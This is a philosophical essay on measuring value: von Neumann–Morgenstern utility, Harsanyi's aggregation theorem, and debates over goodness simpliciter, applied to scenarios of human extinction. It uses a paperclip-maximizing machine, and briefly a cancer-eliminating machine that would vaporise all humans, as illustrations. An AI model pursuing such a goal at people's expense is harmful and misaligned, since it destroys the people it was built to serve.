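Suppose the paperclip machine ranks Unfeeling Machines first and Flourishing last, and in between comes a future in which it has turned half the universe into paperclips. We can give its worst future a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. To find the number for the half-converted universe, we offer the machine a choice between that future for certain and a lottery, with a probability p of Unfeeling Machines and otherwise Flourishing. It takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and the sure thing when p is close to 0. By continuity, there is some p at which it is indifferent. If that happens at 0.5, then

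u(half-converted) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The 0.5 comes from which gambles the machine would accept, not from counting paperclips. Another machine with the same ranking might refuse to gamble until it had an 80% chance of Unfeeling Machines. Its utility for the half-converted universe would be 0.8, although that universe contains only half as many paperclips.

We can now rescale the first machine's utilities. The second scale below multiplies them by 10 and adds 90, and the third subtracts 1.

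| Future | First scale | Second scale | Third scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfeeling Machines | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Half-converted universe | 0.5 | 95 | −0.5 |
| Flourishing | 0 | 90 | −1 |

All three scales describe the same preferences. On the second scale, for instance, the even lottery has an expected utility of 95, which still equals the utility of the half-converted universe. But suppose people stop the machine at the last minute, and Flourishing follows instead of Unfeeling Machines. The machine's utility falls by 100% on the first scale and by 10%, from 100 to 90, on the second. On the third it starts at zero, so the percentage change is undefined.

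The claim that "most of the machine's utility was lost" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a zero, and the machine's preferences don't determine which zero to choose. Temperature in degrees works the same way. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68, does not.

Ratios of differences in utility are the same on every scale. For example, the drop from Unfeeling Machines to the half-converted universe is always half the drop from Unfeeling Machines to Flourishing. So we could measure a loss as a share of the difference in utility between the machine's best and worst futures, but that share depends on which futures we include. If we also included a universe where someone melts every paperclip, and the machine's utility for it were −9 on the first scale, the fall from 1 to 0 would be only a tenth of that difference.

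This problem arises for people as well as machines. Saying that a catastrophe would destroy 90% of the future's value requires a zero point, and ranking futures from worse to better doesn't provide one. A moral theory might provide one, as the total view does by giving an empty future a value of 0. In a 2023 paper on existential catastrophe, Greaves proposes a different way to set the zero.

### Preference, welfare and goodness

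The word "utility" is older than the theorem. Broome (1991) points out in *Utility* that in plain English it means usefulness. Jeremy Bentham narrowed it to a thing's tendency to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", and later utilitarians often used it for happiness itself. Economists then defined utility as the value of a function that represents a person's preferences, but when they judged policies they still used the word for how well off people are.

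In *Lessons from economics*, Broome asks philosophers to give up the second use, because "good" and "wellbeing" already have that meaning and the ambiguity leads to mistakes. In *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), he also suggests that the word may have led some economists to believe, without noticing, that whatever people prefer is better for them.

A person's preferences don't always match their welfare. A parent may prefer dying to letting a child die, so the parent's utility is higher in the outcome where the parent is dead. People also make mistakes about what is good for them. Broome preferred to brush his teeth hard until his dentist hinted that it was wearing them out.

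His example of a flooding valley is more surprising, because nobody in it is ignorant or irrational. A river is about to burst its banks and ruin the farmers on one side, while those on the other side grow rich from the lack of competition. The government can prevent this with tax-funded engineering works, which would leave every farmer modestly prosperous. Nobody knows which way the river will go, and every farmer is optimistic enough to prefer the risk. Yet building the works is better if ruin is dire enough. Leaving the river alone also can't be better for all of them, because if the flood will probably go right, the farmers on the right have poor prospects, whatever they believe.

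A third use of "utility" is to mean moral goodness. The theorem applies to any relation that satisfies the axioms, and "is better than" might satisfy them just as "prefers" does. If so, a utility function can represent how good outcomes are, impartially judged, without referring to anyone's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the formalism of expected utility theory doesn't require the values to be subjective.

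Writers on AI mostly use "utility" to mean preference. A glossary on the forum LessWrong uses the term only for von Neumann–Morgenstern functions and describes it as "explicitly not assumed to be normative". For a paperclip-maximizing machine, an outcome has higher utility if and only if it contains more paperclips. The glossary reserves "value" for what the machine's programmers should want from it.

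### Adding up different agents' utilities

Adding agents' utility functions together does not give a reliable measure of an outcome's value, because the total depends on the scale chosen for each function. Suppose a person called Ann has utilities of 1 for Flourishing, 0.6 for the half-converted universe and 0 for Unfeeling Machines. The table shows the sum of her utilities and the paperclip machine's, first as given and then with one or the other multiplied by 10.

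| Future | Ann + machine | Ann + 10 × machine | 10 × Ann + machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flourishing | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Half-converted universe | 1.1 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Unfeeling Machines | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Each column has a different winner, even though Ann's preferences and the machine's are the same in all three, because multiplying a utility function by 10 changes only its unit. To add the functions, we need to know how many of the machine's units are worth one of Ann's. The theorem doesn't provide that exchange rate because it deals with one agent at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the problem to exam grades. We can't assume that Alice's 10 equals Bob's 10, any more than we can assume that an A in basket weaving equals an A in differential equations.

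Assigning 1 to everyone's best outcome and 0 to everyone's worst doesn't make their utilities comparable. Two people might rank Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff in the same order as places for a holiday, and agree about every lottery between them. For one of them, the options might range from terrible to wonderful, and for the other from bad to slightly less bad. Giving both the same range would treat them as having the same amount at stake.

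The economist John Harsanyi thought we could compare people by imagining ourselves in their place. To compare his pleasure in a new car with a friend's in a new sailboat, he would ask what the boat would do for him if he had the friend's skill and love of sailing. Some economists went further and argued that if the options include everything that shapes a person's preferences, everyone must rank the resulting positions alike, and that this shared ranking would give us a common scale. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, replies that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about, and that comparisons between people need another basis. Imagination helps even less with a machine that has no experiences, since being in its place would not feel like anything.

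Picking an exchange rate between Ann's utility and the machine's would settle whose preferences win, but it would not measure how well either of them does. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* makes this point in a heading: "Sharing decision utility is sharing power, not welfare".

### Harsanyi's theorem

The strongest attempt to get from utilities to moral value is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Utilitarians had long claimed that the goodness of an outcome is the sum of people's welfare, but gave hardly any reason for adding welfare rather than combining it in some other way. Harsanyi derived a sum from three premises, none of which mentions addition.

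Harsanyi stated his premises in terms of preferences. Broome restates them in terms of which prospects are better, where a prospect is a lottery over outcomes. This is an improvement because people can unanimously prefer an option that isn't better for all of them, as the farmers do in the flooding valley example.

The first premise is that, for each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. Completeness, one of these axioms, may again be too strong a requirement, because there may be no answer to whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's.

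The second premise is that the ranking of prospects by how good they are overall, judged impartially, satisfies the same axioms. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this in 1967. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally ill and there is one dose of medicine. It is equally good whether Ann or Ben gets it, so the independence axiom implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than giving it to Ann. Many people think the toss is better because it is fairer. A defender can answer that fairness is part of the outcome, so Ann winning a fair toss is a different outcome from Ann being given the medicine arbitrarily.

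The third premise links the individual rankings to the overall one. If two prospects are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody, it is better overall. Egalitarians have a reason to reject this premise, although it sounds hard to deny. Suppose one coin toss leaves Ann and Ben either both happy or both miserable, and another makes one of them happy and the other miserable. Each of them has the same chances in both cases, so the premise implies that the two prospects are equally good. Egalitarians can object that the second is worse because only the second is certain to produce inequality.

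From these premises it follows that a weighted sum represents overall goodness:

V = a<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub> + b

Each u<sub>i</sub> is a utility function for what is good for person i, and each a<sub>i</sub> is positive. The third premise implies that once we know everyone's expected utility in a prospect, we know how good the prospect is overall. The first two premises imply that an even chance of two prospects has an expected utility halfway between theirs, both for each person and overall. So overall value must be a linear function of people's utilities, that is, a weighted sum plus a constant.

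We can hide the weights by choosing larger or smaller units for different people, but that doesn't make the weights equal in any deeper sense, because the theorem doesn't tell us how to compare Ann's units with Ben's. Greaves accepts in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the theorem leads at most to weighted utilitarianism unless we add a further assumption that everyone counts equally.

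The theorem also assumes a fixed population. Flourishing contains 1,000 billion people who don't exist in Extinction, so the theorem can't rank the two. We can't apply the same sum to both either, because the result would depend on where we set zero. Adding 1 to everyone's utility doesn't change the ranking of futures that contain the same people, but it would raise Flourishing by 1,000 billion relative to Extinction. Choosing that zero means choosing a critical level, which is a question for population axiology.

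### Do the numbers measure welfare?

Harsanyi took his theorem to prove utilitarianism, but Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that it is about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which needn't measure welfare. Even if a person's utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are for that person, it might not show how much better one is than another. Sen, whom Greaves quotes, called these utilities "V-values". He agreed that they help predict choices under uncertainty, but wrote that when the subject is welfare, "there is no obligation to talk about V-values only".

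Kenneth Arrow had given a similar warning in 1951. He pointed out that we could replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale with its square and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers. The original scale is more convenient for stating laws of behaviour, but Arrow thought it had no special ethical significance.

Suppose, for example, that risk to a person's welfare is bad for them, and that their utility is the square root of their welfare. An even chance of welfare 9 or welfare 1 then has an expected utility of (3 + 1)/2 = 2. That makes it exactly as good as a certain welfare of 4, although the average welfare is 5. If we put these utilities into Harsanyi's sum with equal weights, we get:

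| Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Sum of utilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

A utilitarian thinks the first outcome is better. Harsanyi's formula makes the two outcomes equally good, because the second outcome's equal distribution makes up for its lower total. This is a prioritarian result, and Broome thinks the theorem is the best argument for prioritarianism. One odd consequence is that the same curve determines how bad risk is for one person and how bad inequality is between two people, although fairness matters only in the second case.

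Harsanyi replied to Sen that someone who uses these utilities to represent people's interests, but refuses to call them welfare, is engaged in a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Elsewhere he argued that a utility function shows the "subjective importance" people give to their goals. Broome thinks this rests on a misunderstanding of what economists mean by "utility", since the theorem defines the function by its role in choices between lotteries.

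Broome offers a better defence of Harsanyi. He suggests that calling one gain in welfare larger than another may just mean that it counts for more when we weigh the two against each other. If a sure thing is better for Ann than an even gamble, then what she might lose by gambling counts for more than what she might gain. We could conclude that the loss would be larger. This argument is weak on its own, since the gamble might be worse only because risk is bad. But Harsanyi's theorem shows that the same utilities also determine how one person's gains weigh against another's losses, which gives us more reason to think they measure welfare. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark grants that Broome and Mathias Risse had noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think it is enough to rescue Harsanyi's conclusion.

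Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to answer Sen with a proof. They start with an old-fashioned utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by total welfare, w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>, and has no views about risk. They then assume that this person can extend the ranking to lotteries without breaking Harsanyi's conditions. By his theorem, the extended ranking must be a weighted sum of people's utilities, and each person's utility is some increasing function of their welfare. So for some functions f and g<sub>i</sub>,

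f(w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>) = g<sub>1</sub>(w<sub>1</sub>) + … + g<sub>n</sub>(w<sub>n</sub>)

Moving a unit of welfare from Ben to Ann leaves the left side unchanged. Her gain on the right must therefore equal his loss, however well off each of them was beforehand. Under some technical conditions, this is possible only if all the functions are straight lines, which means that utility is just welfare on another scale. The weights may still be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin call a weakness from a utilitarian point of view. A more basic difficulty is that the proof assumes the utilitarian ranking can be extended, and it can't be extended if utility is really the square root of welfare. A critic could accept the proof and conclude that we should give up adding welfare.

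Greaves thinks both sides have misunderstood the dispute. If one cubic package is "twice as big" as another, it could have twice the width, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary talk about size doesn't settle which. She argues that "well-being" was probably indeterminate in the same way before the 1940s. People knew which lives were better, but not precisely what it meant for one improvement to be twice as large as another. Harsanyi gave the word a more exact meaning, and on that meaning his conclusion follows from his premises. There would then be no independent quantity that his numbers could fail to measure. For the same reason, she dismisses Fleurbaey and Mongin's separate symbols for welfare as "just so much uninterpreted mathematics".

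Greaves considers other ways to fix the scale. We could count the distinguishable steps of happiness between two states, or measure brain activity associated with happiness, such as how fast certain neurons fire. But there might be many small steps between two states that seem nearly equal in importance, and few between two that seem far apart. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities at least come from judgements about what is better for someone. I find this persuasive as an explanation of why the argument has lasted so long, though prioritarians will say that their idea of welfare is clear enough for them to disagree with Harsanyi. If Greaves is right, the welfare levels in the five futures are partly stipulated too.

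### A machine with everything it prefers

None of these replies helps to show that a machine's utility counts as moral value. As Broome and Greaves state it, Harsanyi's sum includes only individuals for whom things can be better or worse. A paperclip machine belongs in it only if it is a welfare subject, and having a utility function doesn't make it one. Under the theorem, the machine has a utility function as long as its preferences fit a pattern, and many economics textbooks define a preference as just a disposition to choose one thing over another.

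The machine's goal might even sound humane. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to eliminate cancer. Vaporising every human being would achieve this at once, and the machine's utility would then be as high as it could be.

In Unfeeling Machines, the paperclip machine's utility is likewise at its maximum. Unless the machine has desires of the kind that count towards welfare, that future is worthless on every theory of welfare. A desire theorist who thinks the machine has such desires would still have to say how much welfare it has. They couldn't infer this from its utility of 1, because the same outcome would have a utility of 100 on another scale and 0 on a third.

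## Whether value needs someone to benefit or to judge

Anyone who asks how much value the universe would lose assumes that a universe can be good or bad, and not just good or bad for the beings in it. Mogensen states this assumption before he asks whether humanity's survival would be good. He takes the good to be "agent-neutral, reflecting no particular individual's perspective on the world", and uses it to rank possible worlds, each of which is roughly a complete history of everything. This is goodness simpliciter, which some philosophers think does not exist.

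Others think nothing can be good unless somebody is able to judge it good. A bird can benefit from a warm day without judging anything to be good, so a world with only birds would have beneficiaries but no judges.

### Moore on goodness

G. E. Moore gave the best-known defence of goodness simpliciter in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He thought that goodness, in the sense that matters most for ethics, is an indefinable property, and that whether a thing has it depends only on what the thing is like in itself. He also thought that what we ought to do follows from what is good, so an action is right only if nothing else the agent could have done would have had better results.

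Moore thought that "friendship is good for Ann" could mean only that friendship is good and Ann has it, or that it is good that Ann has it. Either way, the goodness is the same for everybody. Korsgaard, in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, part of a book in progress, finds this astonishing. A man can be tall compared with Ann and short compared with Ben. But on Moore's view, a thing cannot be good relative to Ann and bad relative to Ben, just as the moon cannot be made of rock relative to one of them and of something else relative to the other.

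If Moore is right, Extinction can be worse than Flourishing just because the universe contains less of what is good, even if Extinction is worse for no one.

### The attack from grammar

In 1956 Peter Geach objected that "good" is the wrong kind of adjective for Moore's purposes. A red car is a car and is red, and someone too far away to tell that it's a car can still see that it's red. But what counts as "big" depends on the noun, so a big mouse isn't a big animal. Geach thought "good" was like "big". We know what makes a knife or a burglar good, but without a noun we don't know which standard to apply. He concluded, in words that Korsgaard quotes, that "there is only being a good or bad so-and-so".

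A defender of Moore can supply a noun by suggesting that to be good simpliciter is just to be a good state of affairs. According to *Value Theory*, Geach and Philippa Foot both rejected this because states of affairs are too thin a kind to come with standards. We can judge a knife by how well it cuts because people use knives for cutting, but a state of affairs isn't for anything. Foot suggested that people who seem to be talking about goodness simpliciter mean that something is good for someone they haven't mentioned. "It's good that the asteroid missed" would then mean that it was good for us. Her reading is harder to apply to a painless extinction in which everyone chooses not to have children, because it is unclear who the unmentioned person would be.

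Geach's point about "good" may not carry over to "better". Whether a giraffe is tall depends on whether we compare it with other giraffes or with office buildings, but we don't need to choose a comparison group to say whether it is taller than a particular shed. *Value Theory* raises the possibility that "good" is like "tall", so that the basic facts are about what is better than what. Moore's account of right action needs only a ranking of results, and so does the claim that Extinction is worse than Flourishing.

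If someone called an outcome worse, Judith Jarvis Thomson would ask in what way it is worse. She held that all goodness is goodness in some way, such as being good at chess or good for the liver, and that "there is no such thing as goodness" apart from these. She took Moore to believe that all good things, from good toasters to good tennis players, share a single property.

Tucker (2017), in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, agrees that the property of being good in some way would be useless, because everything would have it. Suppose we found something that wasn't good in any way. It would be a good counterexample to the claim that everything is good in some way, so it would itself be good in some way. By similar reasoning, everything would also be bad in some way. It is also unclear how anyone could increase a goodness that everything already has.

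But Tucker denies that Moore was interested in this property. Moore wrote that what he called "good" was "only one of the predicates for which the word 'good' is commonly used", and he singled it out as the one that depends on a thing's intrinsic nature. Tucker is probably right about Moore, but Thomson could ask her question again. If Moore's property isn't usefulness, skill or benefit to someone, he can say little about what it is, because he thought it indefinable.

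Other philosophers also defend the idea of good simpliciter. Hurka (1987), in *‘Good’ and ‘Good for’*, defines the good as what everyone ought morally to desire and pursue. He thinks that "good for" is the confused expression, because it has four different meanings. Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *In defence of good simpliciter*, examines the arguments of Geach, Foot, Thomson and others and concludes that none gives us good reason to abandon the idea. Even Foot felt the idea's pull, writing in a passage that Tucker quotes that utilitarianism tends to "haunt even those of us who will not believe in it".

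### Kraut's case for doing without it

Richard Kraut makes a different complaint in his book *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011). He thinks that sentences about what is good, period, make sense but are false. In his view, smoking is bad for smokers, but it isn't bad, period. Arpaly (2013), in a review of the book, explains Kraut's comparison of absolute goodness to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Chemists dropped phlogiston when they could explain burning without it, and Kraut thinks that we can likewise explain our reasons for acting without absolute goodness.

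A burn is bad for the person who has it, and that is enough reason to treat it. If the burn is also bad, period, it is bad in two ways, and Kraut can't see what the second adds. He calls this the problem of double value.

One answer is that it explains why other people should care. Kraut says that what is good for a person is what contributes to that person's flourishing. Arpaly asks in what sense it is good that people flourish, when it hardly matters whether crabgrass does. If Kraut replies that we have reasons to help people flourish but not crabgrass, he needs to explain the difference. Arpaly wonders whether he needs a concept of the morally good after all.

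Kraut also thinks that belief in absolute goodness makes people cold. He imagines a mother who teaches her son mathematics because she thinks mathematical knowledge is good, period, without asking whether it will be good for him or anyone else. Arpaly suspects that the example works only because we expect a mother to be devoted to her child. The same woman wouldn't seem cold if she were proving theorems in her office for their own sake. *How to Be a Friend of Absolute Goodness* adds that if thinking about absolute value spoils our relationships, then absolute value gives us reasons not to think in those terms.

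Kraut doesn't object to calling an outcome good if that means only that we have reasons to bring it about. This is close to T. M. Scanlon's "buck-passing" account, on which a thing's goodness isn't a further reason to want it. We eat ice cream because it is pleasant, and when we call it good, we are saying that there are such reasons. Scanlon (2023) says he was trying to replace the view that goodness itself gives us reasons and that there can be more or less of it.

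A buck-passer can therefore say that Flourishing is better than Extinction, meaning that we have more reason to bring it about. But they can't explain this by saying that Extinction has less value in it, because on their view the reasons come from things such as the happiness of the people who would live, rather than from value itself. Saying that the universe loses value is at best shorthand for this explanation.

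### Korsgaard on adding up goods

Korsgaard is willing to call some things "just-plain-good", but she argues that goodness is a relation rather than a property. On her view, everything good is good for someone, and this explains why it is good.

She thinks Moore's translations of "good for" get the explanation backwards. Carrots are good for rabbits because they meet a need that rabbits have, not because carrots are good things that rabbits happen to have. Otherwise, a carrot would also be good for a cat that had one. Similarly, friendship answers to something in people's nature that a solitary tortoise lacks. On Moore's other translation, saying that friends are good for Ann means that it is good that Ann has friends. But the obvious reason why that is good is that it is good for Ann.

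Carrots fit Korsgaard's view better than great books do, since it is at least as natural to say that reading great books is good for us because the books are good as to say the reverse. Susan Wolf makes this claim about works of philosophy, and denies that their benefits to us can explain what is good about them.

One could also accept both kinds of goodness without explaining either in terms of the other. Korsgaard calls this a non-starter in *On Having a Good* (2014), partly because it leaves a puzzle about why we use the same word for both. Rowland offers an answer in *Reasons as the Unity among the Varieties of Goodness* (2016), which analyses goodness simpliciter, goodness for someone and goodness of a kind in terms of the reasons that certain agents have for favourable attitudes, so that all three have something in common.

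Korsgaard objects to adding up different people's happiness, as the totals in the earlier discussion of population ethics do. She imagines Adam and Bella, who have 6 units of happiness each. Taking some chocolate from Adam and giving it to Bella, who loves it more, would leave him with 5 and her with 9, raising the total from 12 to 14. But she argues that there is no Adam-plus-Bella for whom this is better. It is better for Bella and worse for Adam, "and that is all there is to say". The 10,000 billion units in Flourishing are also a sum across different people, so on her view they don't measure how good that future is.

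Korsgaard allows us to compare what is at stake for different people. Someone who is drowning has a stronger claim on our help than someone who would like a chocolate, and she thinks we should save the drowning person even if we could have given chocolates to thousands instead. But she doesn't think we must save five people rather than one other person. She sides with John Taurek, who would toss a coin to give everybody an equal chance. If we told the one person that he should die for the other five because five deaths are worse than one, Taurek thinks he could reasonably ask, "Worse for whom?"

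Most people find this hard to accept, and the argument for it has a gap. A total might help us rank outcomes without being good for anyone, just as the average height of a class need not be any pupil's height. Harsanyi's theorem starts from what is good for each person and still derives a sum. To avoid this result, Korsgaard would have to reject one of his premises, most likely the one that gives prospects a complete overall ranking. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, Kahane (2013) thinks that even if things are good and bad only for sentient beings, we can still compare the overall difference that they make.

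#### Worlds with different inhabitants

A second difficulty for Korsgaard is that some worlds seem better than others even though they have no inhabitants in common. She compares two worlds. In the first, the population suits the available resources, everyone has enough, and people live in constitutional democracies. The second, which she calls the Recognizable World, is overcrowded, people fight over food and water, and tyrannies flourish. If different people live in each, nobody is better off in the first than they would have been in the second.

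She accepts that we can't compare the two worlds just by looking at them. But we can ask which we should create if we could, and she thinks a creator has a duty to make as good a world as possible for "whoever gets created". The creator owes this duty to the inhabitants as inhabitants, whichever individuals they turn out to be. Similarly, parents can owe something to their children, and we can owe something to the planet's future inhabitants, before anyone knows who they will be. Destroying the Recognizable World if it already existed, and replacing it with the happier world, would be different because it would be worse for many people and better for nobody.

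This solution works well for comparing Flourishing with Lasting Misery, because both contain people to whom a creator would owe a decent life. It doesn't obviously help with Extinction, because the duty falls on a creator "who is going to create sentient beings", and a creator who creates nobody hasn't wronged anyone. To explain why we should choose Flourishing over an empty future, Korsgaard would need a reason for creating people at all.

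### What the critics can still say against extinction

Like defenders of person-affecting views, the critics of goodness simpliciter can condemn an extinction for what it does to the people it kills. Kraut thinks that death is usually worse for a person than for a mouse because the person has more to lose. Korsgaard thinks that we owe it to each person separately to save their life if we can do so without great sacrifice. If we did not prevent a war that threatens everyone, we would fail each of its victims, so she usually doesn't need to count them to say that we should prevent it.

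The number of people affected matters more when a government can't pay for everything. Suppose it can afford either a vaccine that will save a million people now or a defence against an asteroid that would probably never come. People who favour the defence usually point to the enormous number of future lives at stake. Korsgaard rejects that kind of argument, but she could still appeal to the claims of particular people, or to duties towards whoever lives after us.

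Kraut, whose book includes a chapter on human extinction, has defended a duty to keep the world populated with human beings for as long as the universe allows, based on beneficence and the goods that human lives make possible. But beneficence doesn't clearly favour human beings. If we could give our descendants much better lives by turning them into something else, as might have happened in Happy Successors, beneficence might require us to do so.

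Foot could say something similar about benevolence. She accepted that benevolent people aim at the good of others and can call an outcome good for that reason, although she thought justice limits what they may do to bring it about. A benevolent person might well hope that future generations live and do well. That hope would rest on what a good person cares about and would require no view about how good the universe is.

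In *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, Abma surveys the arguments that one of the two concepts is incoherent or superfluous and finds that they "have not yet proven decisive". He suggests looking instead at our considered judgements about which things have value. Philosophers have long tested these judgements by imagining worlds with few or no minds.

### Worlds with no one to see them

The four best-known examples differ in whom they leave out.

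| Example | What it contains | Does anyone benefit? | Can anyone judge? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moore's beautiful world | Magnificent scenery | No | No |
| Ross's universe | No minds of any kind | No | No |
| Routley's last man | One man, who destroys all other life | Perhaps, until he kills it | Only the man |
| Bykvist's egrets | Happy birds | Yes | No |

Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever seen or could ever see. One contains everything we admire in nature, such as mountains and sunsets, and the other is a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. It's hard to judge this case fairly, because we imagine the beautiful world by picturing it, and we enjoy the picture. But Moore, whom Kahane quotes, thought that the value of beauty without an observer was "so small as to be negligible", and by 1912 he had come to believe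 that nothing is good in itself unless it involves some feeling.

Kahane points out that strange conclusions follow if unseen scenery has much value. Mars has grand canyons, and there are probably trillions more elsewhere. Together, their value might outweigh that of everything that has ever happened to anyone on Earth. Yet few people would call it a marked improvement if an asteroid wiped out all life here and left magnificent craters. He thinks we should say either that scenery has value only as something to contemplate, or that no amount of it could outweigh the value of sentient beings.

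Kraut, surprisingly, tries to agree with Moore that the beautiful world is better. He says one world can be better than another in the same way that one box can be larger than another, without there being a property of largeness that it has more of. Arpaly finds the comparison confusing. If a world can be better without being better for anyone, Kraut's view is much less radical than it seems. She thinks he should instead say that we have overwhelming reasons to bring about one world and not the other.

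W. D. Ross, whose views about value were otherwise close to Moore's, disagreed with him about worlds without minds. In an imaginary universe with no minds, he wrote, "you will fail to find anything in it you can call good in itself". Ross was as firm a realist as Moore and thought that some things are good whatever anyone believes about them, but he thought that all of these things involve minds. So the fact that a dead universe seems worthless doesn't show that value depends on our opinions.

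In 1973, Richard Routley described a "last man" who has survived the collapse of civilisation and destroys every living thing he can. We can suppose he does so painlessly. No other humans exist or ever will. If only the interests of humans matter, he does nothing wrong, and Routley thought this showed that we needed a new, environmental ethic.

The case has persuaded many people that nature has final value, but it mixes several reasons for objecting to the destruction. Animals die in it, and a believer in goodness-for can say that this is bad for them. Plants may have a good of their own too. We may also disapprove of the man because wanton destruction shows an ugly character, whatever we think of the result. A cleaner test would replace him with a lightning strike that burns down the last forest on a planet without animals. Some people will still feel that something good has been lost, but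 the feeling is weaker.

In a 2009 paper, Krister Bykvist imagined a world that contains happy egrets but no agents, past, present or future. Nearly everyone would say that the egrets' happiness is good. Korsgaard can agree, since it is good for the egrets. The case is awkward for accounts like Rowland's, which explain goodness by the reasons agents have for favouring things. Nobody in the egrets' world has such reasons, and nobody could create that world, since anyone who did would be an agent in its past.

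One reply is that the relevant agents can be outside the world they are evaluating. We exist, can think about the egrets, and have reason to be glad at the thought of them. This reply is even easier to give about a real extinction. If humans died out and other animals survived, the egrets' world would have agents in its past, some of whom had the chance to prevent or permit the extinction.

### Where value comes from

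For a value realist, the egrets' happiness is good whatever anyone thinks, just as their nests have a certain weight whether or not anyone weighs them. Realists must then explain how we could know such facts about value. Sharon Street argues that evolution shaped our judgements about value by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce. She concludes that if value were independent of those judgements, their accuracy would be a remarkable coincidence.

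Street, a constructivist, writes, "Things are valuable ultimately because we value them, not the other way around" (quoted in Greif 2025, *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*). In her view, people can still be wrong about what is valuable. A judgement is correct if it stands up to scrutiny from the standpoint of the person's other values, given the facts. Street imagines two simple organisms, one that values only survival and another that values only death. If both come across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason not to eat it and the second has a reason to eat it, whether or not they know about the poison. Neither is mistaken in valuing what it does, because nothing outside its own standpoint could show that it was.

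The problem with this view is that some standpoints are horrible. Greif mentions an ideally coherent Caligula, whose goal is to make others suffer. If he has his facts right and none of his other values count against torture, then he has most reason to torture. Similarly, if the machines in Unfeeling Machines value paperclips, rather than just being disposed to make them, they aren't wrong by their own standards to prefer that future to Flourishing. We can still oppose them, but we can't expect to show every possible valuer by argument that they are mistaken.

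Korsgaard writes that "all value came into existence with life", since living things were the first for which anything could be good or bad. But she thinks that what is good for a creature has a claim on us only from the point of view of agents, who have to decide what to aim at. She concludes in *On Having a Good* that "valuing is prior to value". These agents may not have to be human. If an egret going after a fish is treating something as worth pursuing, its world contains a valuer, even if no one there can judge whether that world is good.

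These accounts differ on when value would end. On Korsgaard's view, value wouldn't end with the last human, since animals might live on for a billion years or more. Ross could agree, if animals have minds of the right kind. The early Moore would also attribute a little value to unseen scenery, which could outlast both humans and animals. A constructivist who thought that only humans were valuers might seem committed to saying that value would end with us, even if animals' lives were still going very well.

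### Judging an empty future from the present

A constructivist can still say that a future without us would be good or bad, because we can judge it now by our present standards. Similarly, a historian can estimate what a Roman villa would cost in today's dollars, although the Romans had no dollars. By our standards, the suffering of animals after our extinction would be bad and their happiness good. An empty universe would be disappointing by those standards because it would lack nearly everything we care about, even if nobody were there to judge it.

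Kahane distinguishes the source of value from the scope of an evaluation. The source is whatever makes things valuable, which might be our attitudes, and the scope is how much we are taking into account, which might be one street or the whole history of the universe. Kahane argues that value can come from us and still extend beyond Earth, though people often assume it can't. Someone who doesn't believe in objective value can still find the stars beautiful, he says, just as philosophers who deny that numbers exist independently of us can still calculate the age of the universe.

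For the same reason, even if value comes from human attitudes, some of the things we value might still exist, and still be good, after the last human dies.

It sounds odd that attitudes on Earth today could make something good or bad millions of years from now. Kahane says it should sound equally odd that the agony of a dying prehistoric mammal was bad because of attitudes people formed millions of years later. He thinks that if this is a problem, it is a problem for the idea that our attitudes are the source of value, not for making judgements about the whole universe. Constructivists can answer that our attitudes don't change the animal's pain, but explain what we are doing when we call it bad. A realist will say that this misses the point, because the pain would have been just as bad if humans had never evolved. The constructivist can agree, since we can judge a world without us by our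 own standards. Much of their disagreement is about whether this captures what the realist means.

Greif doubts that Street's theory lets us judge distant times at all. He imagines Alex, who once belonged to the Ku Klux Klan and now deeply regrets it. In the example, Alex was not misinformed about anything at the time, and none of his other values counted decisively against racism. On Street's theory, he therefore had no conclusive reason to stay out of the Klan, so it is false that he shouldn't have joined, and his regret is a mistake. Likewise, if Alex's values will one day be completely different, he can't correctly judge the person he will become. Greif calls this evaluative shortsightedness. He suggests constructivists might reply that regret really expresses what we value now, but they would then have to explain why regret seems to be about the past.

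Street holds that Alex's own standpoint at the time determines what he had reason to do. Letting him judge his past by his present values might seem to avoid the problem, but it would make the truth about his reasons depend on who is speaking. She rejects this because she wants two people who disagree about what Alex should have done to be disagreeing about the same thing.

Greif's argument is more troubling for Happy Successors than for Extinction because it concerns people with standpoints of their own. The successors have no human interests, and on Street's theory their reasons depend on their values, not ours. We might call their civilisation a waste, but we couldn't correctly say that they had reason to live differently. Extinction leaves a future with no one in it, so the only reasons at issue are those of people alive today. Most of us value things that we want to outlast us, and a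 constructivist can say that we therefore have reason to prevent Extinction. Someone whose values really gave no support to humanity's survival would have no such reason.

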